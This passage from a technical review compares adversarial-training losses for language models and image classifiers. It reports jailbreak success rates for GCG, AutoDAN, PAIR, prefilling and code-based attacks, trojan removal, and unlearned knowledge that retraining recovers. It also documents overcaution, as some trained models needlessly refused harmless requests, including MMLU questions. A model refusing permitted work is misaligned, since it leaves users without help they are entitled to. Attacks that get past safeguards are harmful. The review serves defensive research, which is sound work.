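Here $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $\delta_i$ is the change to the embedding of token i. The outer step of their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

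$$\underbrace{-\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward the refusal}}\;+\;\underbrace{\tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{away from the harmful answer}}\;-\;\underbrace{\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{usefulness}}$$

The last term uses ordinary conversations $(x_u,y_u)$, with seven for every harmful request. Without such a term, a model can lower the cost by refusing every request.

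Suppose that under attack the refusal has a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.1. The toward term is 0.80 and can't fall below zero. The away term is −1.15 and has no minimum: reducing the harmful answer's probability to 0.001 lowers it to −3.45, and training could continue indefinitely. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore made both terms almost flat below a cut-off. (Their printed formula flattens them above it, which contradicts their description.)

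Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model $f_{\theta_0}$ on the clean prompt:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which means the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should be about 7.4 times what it was in the original model. Overshooting the target raises the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything. The paper puts a minus sign in front of the square, but minimising the loss in that form would push h away from its target.

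### Savings and side effects

Xhonneux and colleagues count 166 million forward and backward passes in a full R2D2 training run. They count about 553,000 for CAPO (299 times fewer) and 234,000 for CAT (708 times fewer).

The table shows how often three attacks succeeded on 40 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN and PAIR are automated searches that produce more natural text than GCG. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

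| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
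| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

The gains against GCG are large, but CAT did little or nothing against PAIR on two of the three models. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the CAPO loss but no perturbations, the number of requests on which GCG succeeded changed by only one, so the gains come from the perturbations.

R2D2's needless refusals had gone unnoticed because common benchmarks leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. Without the template, the R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the original Zephyr. With it, the model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, and the Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217. The R2D2 model also refused "Tell me a story" but answered a more polite version of the same request, so it had partly learned to refuse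 the blunt phrasing of the harmful requests in its training. CAT also lowered Zephyr's score for conversation quality from 7.28 to 5.51 out of ten, a drop that MMLU barely reflects.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. Let f be the layers up to some point and g the rest. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, minimised

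$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is Madry's cost with the perturbation applied to the activations instead of the input, but its purpose is different. Casper and colleagues wanted to prevent failures for which developers have no example input, and they hypothesized that such failures are easier to trigger by perturbing activations. They did not expect anyone to attack the activations directly.

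Casper and colleagues tested whether adversarial training could remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a planted keyword sets off. In Llama-2-7B, training against latent attacks removed trojans better than training against embedding attacks with one dataset and worse with another. With some settings, both methods entrenched the trojans further. The researchers did not test jailbreaks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did, using an attack that aims for a particular harmful answer. If P(c) is the probability of the refusal and P(r) that of the harmful answer, both under attack, the two sides minimise

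$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P(r)-\log\big(1-P(c)\big),\qquad L_{\text{defence}}=-\log P(c)-\log\big(1-P(r)\big)$$

A third term preserves usefulness, either by training on ordinary conversations or by penalising the KL divergence from the original model's output on those conversations. The attack perturbs only the prompt's activations, at four layers, with a separate limit for each layer.

Here the away term, −log(1 − P(r)), can't fall below zero. At P(r) = 0.1 it is about 0.11, so lowering P(r) further barely reduces the loss, and the term needs no cut-off. Xhonneux and colleagues had tried this form but could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues made it work, but with a different attack and different models, so it is unclear why the results differed.

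They compared ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B with a version that adds embedding and latent attacks. The first four rows give attack success rates.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker starts the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompts with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
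| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

On Llama-2-7B, the same combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, using over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand and reported that the method is hard to tune.

They also used latent attacks to make models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. Some of that knowledge remained. Retraining on two examples recovered 74.7% of the lost performance on average, or 59.9% when the forgetting had included latent attacks.

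### Newer costs and stronger tests

*MixAT* (2025) combines embedding attacks with attacks on real text, and reports that the mixture generalises better than either kind alone. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the existing attacks and replaced the average of the adversarial losses $L_i$. Their method, WARDEN, minimises

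$$\lambda\rho+\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\tau}\Big),\qquad \tau=\lambda+\kappa$$

where ρ limits how far the weights on the examples may depart from equal, κ is a small constant, and training adjusts λ. Each example's weight in the update is proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. With τ = 1 and losses of 0.5 and 2.0, the harder example gets 82% of the weight. MART and GAIRAT follow a similar idea for images.

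Zhang, Birrell and colleagues also retrained CAT and CAPO from the public code. The table averages results from four tests on 40 requests: the plain request, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. For WARDEN, it shows the more robust of two variants where both were tested.

| Model | Training | Average attack success | GCG | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5% | 22.5% | 90% |
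| Zephyr-7B | CAT with WARDEN | 3.9% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 22.5% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO with WARDEN | 12.1% | 5% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 1.3% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.0% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3% | 22.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT with WARDEN | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 3.1% | 12.5% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT with WARDEN | 1.3% | 5% | 100% |

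Reweighting helps, but two of its largest gains came with a jump in needless refusals. The CAT results are more worrying, because the retrained Llama-3-8B was no more robust than the original. GCG succeeded on 22.5% of requests against it, compared with 2.5% against a CAT model that others had already released. Two runs of nominally the same method can evidently differ by more than many reported improvements.

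Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models still fail when someone rewords or translates a request. They attribute this to training data that covers too little of what people write. Their method, DAT, uses a second language model to generate more varied training prompts and then applies embedding attacks.

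Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, instead vary the attack. Earlier latent attacks aim at one fixed answer or push along one direction, so they tend to produce the same kind of harmful response. Chen and colleagues learn many directions at once. They add each direction v to the activations of an early layer, measure the average shift c(v) that it causes in a later layer, and maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix of shifts:

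$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K}\big\lVert[\,c(v_1),\dots,c(v_K)\,]\big\rVert_*$$

Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are perpendicular but only 1.41 if they are identical, so the attack increases the norm by pointing its shifts in different directions. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all of these shifts and to keep its original answers to harmless requests.

The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. The attack columns give scores for how harmful the answers were, not success rates, and the average covers seven attacks. Needless refusals are measured on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

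| Training | GCG | Code-based attack | Average of seven | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 22.3 | 15.7 | 10.0% |
| Targeted latent training | 4.5 | 19.2 | 6.6 | 38.4% |
| DAT | 3.3 | 19.0 | 6.3 | 27.4% |
| Target-free | 2.2 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 19.5% |

The older methods cut GCG's score by more than 80% but barely affected an attack that hides the request in code. Even the best method nearly doubled needless refusals. The 38.4% for targeted latent training is far above the 0.2% that Sheshadri and colleagues measured on the same base model with easier prompts and their own training set-up. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench, which may make their refusal rate look better than it is. The seven attacks are standard, and one designed for the new defence could do better.

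In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as all 512 did, which supports the view that variety matters more than number.

### What carries over from images

Training alternates between attacks and weight updates much as it does for images. In one check for gradient masking, Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding attack broke every model when the perturbation had no limit, which is reassuring. Single-step training also looked better than it does on CIFAR-10. One-step CAPO lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. This result comes from one small model and 40 requests, so it doesn't rule out a collapse elsewhere.

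The perturbation limit has no agreed value. People can judge by eye whether a change to a photograph is small enough, but no such test exists for a vector of activations. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average size of an embedding, with values from 0.05 to 0.3, though their text and their table of settings give different values for two models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reimplements latent training with an absolute limit of 6.0 at four layers. Casper and colleagues concede that they had no principled way to choose the perturbation size.

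A request has many acceptable answers and many harmful ones instead of a single correct label, so another model has to judge whether an attack succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues used two such judges to grade the original Llama-2-7B under the many-shot attack and got success rates of 20.8% with one and 94.9% with the other.

The lack of a label also changes which attack to train on. Engstrom and colleagues objected to training image classifiers on targeted attacks, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that training language models on untargeted latent attacks gave much worse protection against prefilling and GCG than training on targeted ones. A likely reason is that most ways of avoiding a refusal produce harmless nonsense, so an untargeted attack may cause failures that don't matter.

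The biggest difference is that a low worst-case loss no longer rules out attacks that use real prompts, even if the min-max problem is solved perfectly. A jailbreak replaces or adds whole tokens, which can move the embeddings far outside the ball, and nearly all the points inside the ball match no text.

Whether robustness to embedding attacks transfers to other attacks is an empirical question. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with only four data points. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies the transfer mathematically, in a simplified model with linear attention and a linear embedding. Its analysis covers attacks that add an adversarial suffix, as GCG does, but not attacks that use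 rewording, translation or code, against which the trained models have done worst.

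## The costs compared: what the loss contributes and what it does not

The loss functions described so far differ in what the attack searches for, what the optimiser then minimises, and how they use clean images. In the table, a pass is one forward and one backward run through the network, and k is the number of attack steps. Ordinary training takes one pass per image. The last row covers loss functions that use random perturbations instead of an attack.

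| Cost | The attack raises | The optimiser lowers | Clean images | Passes per image | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow's mixed cost | Cross-entropy, in one step | Average of clean and attacked cross-entropy | Half the weight | 2 | Little protection against multi-step attacks |
| Mądry's min-max cost | Cross-entropy, in many steps | Attacked cross-entropy | Not used | k + 1 | Robust overfitting |
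| Wong and Kolter's bound | Nothing (a proof replaces the attack) | Upper limit on the worst cross-entropy | Not used | 100 to 1,000 times ordinary training time on MNIST | Large loss of clean accuracy |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Probability of a chosen wrong class | Clean and attacked cross-entropy, plus distance between logits | In both terms | About k + 2 | Loss surface that defeats short attacks |
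| TRADES | Divergence between clean and attacked outputs | Clean cross-entropy plus that divergence | Only they are compared with the label | About k + 2 | Gradient masking when the penalty is light |
| MART | Cross-entropy | Boosted attacked cross-entropy plus a weighted divergence | In the penalty only | About k + 2 | Lower clean accuracy |
| BETA-AT | Lead of each wrong class in turn | Attacked cross-entropy | Not used | 9k + 1 with ten classes | Computation grows with the number of classes |
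| Average-case costs | Nothing (perturbations are random) | Average or upper tail of the loss | Not used | One per sample | Little protection against deliberate attacks |

### Three costs under the same conditions

Published scores are a poor basis for comparing loss functions because the networks differ in size and training data. Two papers from 2026 allow a fairer comparison, since each reports results for networks trained with PGD, TRADES and MART under matching conditions, as baselines for its own method.

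In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers, for 100 epochs each with a ten-step attack. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B, a vision transformer already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, all at ε = 8/255.

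| Dataset and network | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.04% / 44.28% | 84.02% / 46.98% | 81.92% / 45.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 87.57% / 48.18% | 86.39% / 49.33% | 86.79% / 48.51% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 85.04% / 41.16% | 86.24% / 41.38% | 75.91% / 44.73% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.26% / 21.26% | 59.02% / 23.05% | 57.92% / 22.19% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.71% / 23.70% | 61.88% / 25.51% | 61.39% / 23.96% |
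| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 50.33% / 16.42% | 49.95% / 14.80% | 48.05% / 16.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-34-10 | 52.78% / 18.79% | 53.96% / 18.20% | 52.06% / 19.31% |

The best and worst losses are 1.1 to 3.6 points apart under AutoAttack, and none is best in every comparison. TRADES is the most robust on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the convolutional networks, but the least robust on Tiny ImageNet. The tables in the two papers don't include variation between runs, so a one-point difference could be due to chance. TRADES beats PGD training in all four CIFAR comparisons with convolutional networks, which is more convincing than any one of those gaps.

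On both convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, MART ranked first under PGD-20, but TRADES ranked first under AutoAttack, the stronger test. With the ResNet-18, MART's robust accuracy fell from 52.12% under PGD-20 to 45.88% under AutoAttack, while TRADES's fell from 51.59% to 46.98%.

MART's largest gain over TRADES was on ViT-B, where it scored 3.4 points higher under AutoAttack but 10.3 points lower on clean accuracy. A heavier penalty in TRADES can also raise robustness while lowering clean accuracy, so a comparison at one setting doesn't show whether MART offers a better tradeoff or only a different one.

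### The same cost in different hands

Results for a single loss function vary as much as results for different loss functions. The next table lists accuracies under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 from three groups that each trained their own wide residual networks.

| Trained by | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | 47.66% | 56.61% | – |
| Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), best checkpoint | 52.68% | 56.40% | 58.56% |
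| Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), last checkpoint | 49.31% | 53.16% | 57.39% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) | 51.58% | 52.69% | 53.05% |

TRADES beats PGD training by 9.0 points in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, by 3.7 at the best checkpoints of Wang, Zou and colleagues, and by 1.1 in the 2026 runs. MART beats TRADES by 2.2 points at those best checkpoints and by 0.4 in the 2026 runs. In both cases, the group that proposed the loss measured a larger advantage than a later group with no stake in it.

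This could happen without anyone cheating, because researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Gonçalves and colleagues' TRADES network also had higher clean accuracy than the original, 86.39% against 84.92%, so they may have used a lighter penalty.

Pang and colleagues warned in an earlier paper, from 2020, that a small change in weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, could outweigh the gain from a new method. Gonçalves and colleagues set weight decay to 0.0005, and Wang, Ding and Wang set it to 0.0001. Each group used the same value for all three costs, so the first table of results allows fair comparisons within a row, but not between the ViT-B row and the others.

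### Mixing clean images into the worst-case cost

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues list 85.25% clean and 45.89% robust accuracy for Goodfellow's mixed cost, and 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry's. Taken at face value, these figures mean that leaving out the clean loss raises clean accuracy by about two points, which would be odd.

The appendix explains part of this. Zhang and colleagues trained the mixed network themselves, replacing its one-step attack with a multi-step one because a network trained with the one-step version could not resist PGD. They took the other pair of figures from Athalye and colleagues' evaluation of Mądry's network. When they trained a network of the same architecture with Mądry's cost, it reached 85.49% on clean images and 47.66% under attack. The mixed network scored 0.2 points lower than this on clean images and 1.8 lower under attack.

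So the clean term doesn't seem to have helped here. Mądry's loss function already pushes the clean loss down, since the clean image is in the ball. Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, at a larger ε, slightly favored mixed batches, which were ahead by 0.2 points on MNIST and 0.6 on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack. With single runs and gaps this small, neither result is a good reason to prefer one loss over the other.

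### Whether training needs the worst case

Finding the worst perturbation takes most of the computation in adversarial training, so a loss that didn't require it would make training faster. Zhang and colleagues tested two such losses on the same architecture. One, from 2016, penalises differences between the outputs for an image and for a copy with random Gaussian noise. The network trained with it reached 94.64% accuracy on clean images, close to the 95.29% of an ordinary network, but only 0.15% under PGD-20. The other, from 2017, penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and gave 95.34% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD-20.

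Random perturbations may still be the right target for someone worried about sensor noise rather than attackers. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds of training on probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. Its benchmark, PRBench, covers 222 networks, seven datasets and ten architectures.

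The costs aimed at random perturbations have the form

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal R\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big)\big],\qquad \delta\ \text{random}$$

where $\mathcal R$ summarises the losses at the sampled points. It can be their average, or the average of the worst few, known as the conditional value-at-risk. Suppose ten random perturbations give a loss of 0.1 eight times, 1.0 once and 2.0 once. The average is 0.38 and the average of the worst fifth is 1.5. An attack might find a point with a loss of 3.0 that none of the ten samples came near.

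In most cases, worst-case training resisted even random perturbations better than training on losses averaged over them, with little or no extra computation. This is possible because a network that classifies every point in the perturbation ball correctly also classifies random points in it correctly, while an average loss hardly changes when the network is wrong on only a millionth of the ball. The averaged losses gave higher clean accuracy, though, and a smaller gap between training and test performance. A hybrid, which trains on attacks surrounded by many other successful attacks, combined the advantages of both but took longer to train.

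Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, keep the attack but reduce the influence of its most extreme results. They draw several attacked versions of an image, using gradient steps with added noise, and minimise a weighted sum of the losses $L_i$:

$$\sum_i w_iL_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-cL_i}}{\sum_j e^{-cL_j}}$$

With c = 1 and losses of 0.5 and 2.0, the weights are 0.82 and 0.18. The cost is 0.77, compared with a plain average of 1.25 and a maximum of 2.0. WARDEN, the language-model method, instead gives the larger loss the larger weight.

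The cost is closer to an average-case cost than its name suggests. In theory, the attack samples each point with probability proportional to $e^{cL}$ times its probability under Gaussian noise around the image. Weighting by $e^{-cL}$ cancels the $e^{cL}$ factor, so with unlimited samples the cost becomes the average loss under Gaussian noise. With a few samples, all from an attack, it behaves more like adversarial training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report consistently better resistance to random rather than worst-case perturbations, both with the method itself and when the weights are added to PGD training.

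### How much the other causes contribute

Some of the experiments already described change one thing at a time, which allows a rough comparison with the choice of loss.

| Change | Comparison | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best of PGD training, TRADES and MART | Seven settings, AutoAttack | +1.1 to +3.6 points |
| ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 | Same cost and dataset, AutoAttack | +1.8 to +3.9 points |
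| Last checkpoint to best checkpoint | PGD training on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues | +8.2 points |
| 500,000 extra images | PGD training, best checkpoints, Rice and colleagues | +6.5 points |
| PGD-20 to AutoAttack as the test | Seven settings, same networks | −1.5 to −6.2 points |

The effects do not simply add up. Extra images also reduce overfitting, for instance, so they leave less for early stopping to recover.

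The larger network has about four times as many weights as the ResNet-18 and needs twelve times the computation per image. A larger network does not always score higher, though. ViT-B has nearly twice as many weights as the larger network and scored lower, although its training settings were different. The choice of which weights to train also matters. With Mądry's loss on ViT-B, updating every weight gave 41.16% accuracy under AutoAttack. LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small added matrices, gave 38.63%. Wang, Ding and Wang's method, which updates only the 3.6% of weights that respond most to attacks, gave 41.61%.

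The choice of test can exaggerate a new method's advantage over the baselines. Gonçalves and colleagues' module rescales the activations of one layer and adds two terms to the training loss. On a PGD-trained ResNet-18, it raised accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD-20 but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. When they switched the module off in the trained network, accuracy fell by 7.1 points under PGD-20 and only 0.6 under AutoAttack, so at test time the rescaling probably mostly hinders PGD. Most of the gain under AutoAttack comes from the changed training.

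Data may matter most in the long run. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. They proved that minimising the worst-case 0-1 loss moves the decision boundary from the ideal one by at most a multiple of √ε, or of ε if the ideal boundary is smooth. The worst-case objective therefore need not distort the classifier much when ε is small.

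Their guarantee for finite data, however, requires a number of examples that grows like $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where d is the number of pixel values and C is at least 1.5. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that is more than $10^{6900}$ images. This number is sufficient, not necessary, but the guarantee does not cover CIFAR-10's actual training set of 50,000 images.

### What changed at the top of the leaderboard

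RobustBench ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and its maintainers accept stronger attacks when people find them. A 2019 network by Yair Carmon and colleagues, which used extra unlabelled images, scores 59.53%, according to RobustBench. In 2020, Sven Gowal and colleagues reached 65.88% with a WRN-70-16 trained on extra images. Robey and colleagues list later leaders, including a 2023 WRN-70-16 by Zekai Wang and colleagues, at 70.69%.

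These networks trained with TRADES or a close variant of it rather than a new loss, while the data and the networks themselves changed. The 2023 work used images from a better generative model. Its WRN-28-10 scored 67.31%, compared with 63.44% for a 2021 WRN-28-10 that also trained on generated images. For the WRN-70-16, the scores were 70.69% and 66.11%. These gains of 3.9 and 4.6 points are larger than any difference between losses in the controlled runs, although the amount of data and the length of training may also have differed.

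Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that, as of July 2026, the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard was MeanSparse, a WRN-94-16 with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a 2024 WRN-94-16 by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues first. The rankings conflict less than they seem to, because MeanSparse modifies the activations of an already trained network and is not itself a training loss. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network with TRADES, on far more generated images than earlier groups had used.

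The ten most robust networks are also more accurate on clean images, averaging 93.65% against 87.49% for all 98. Clean and robust accuracy can therefore rise together, given enough data and computation. Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained ones. Bunzel compared the two kinds, matching networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found an average gap of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. MeanSparse is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, which reaches 99.5%.
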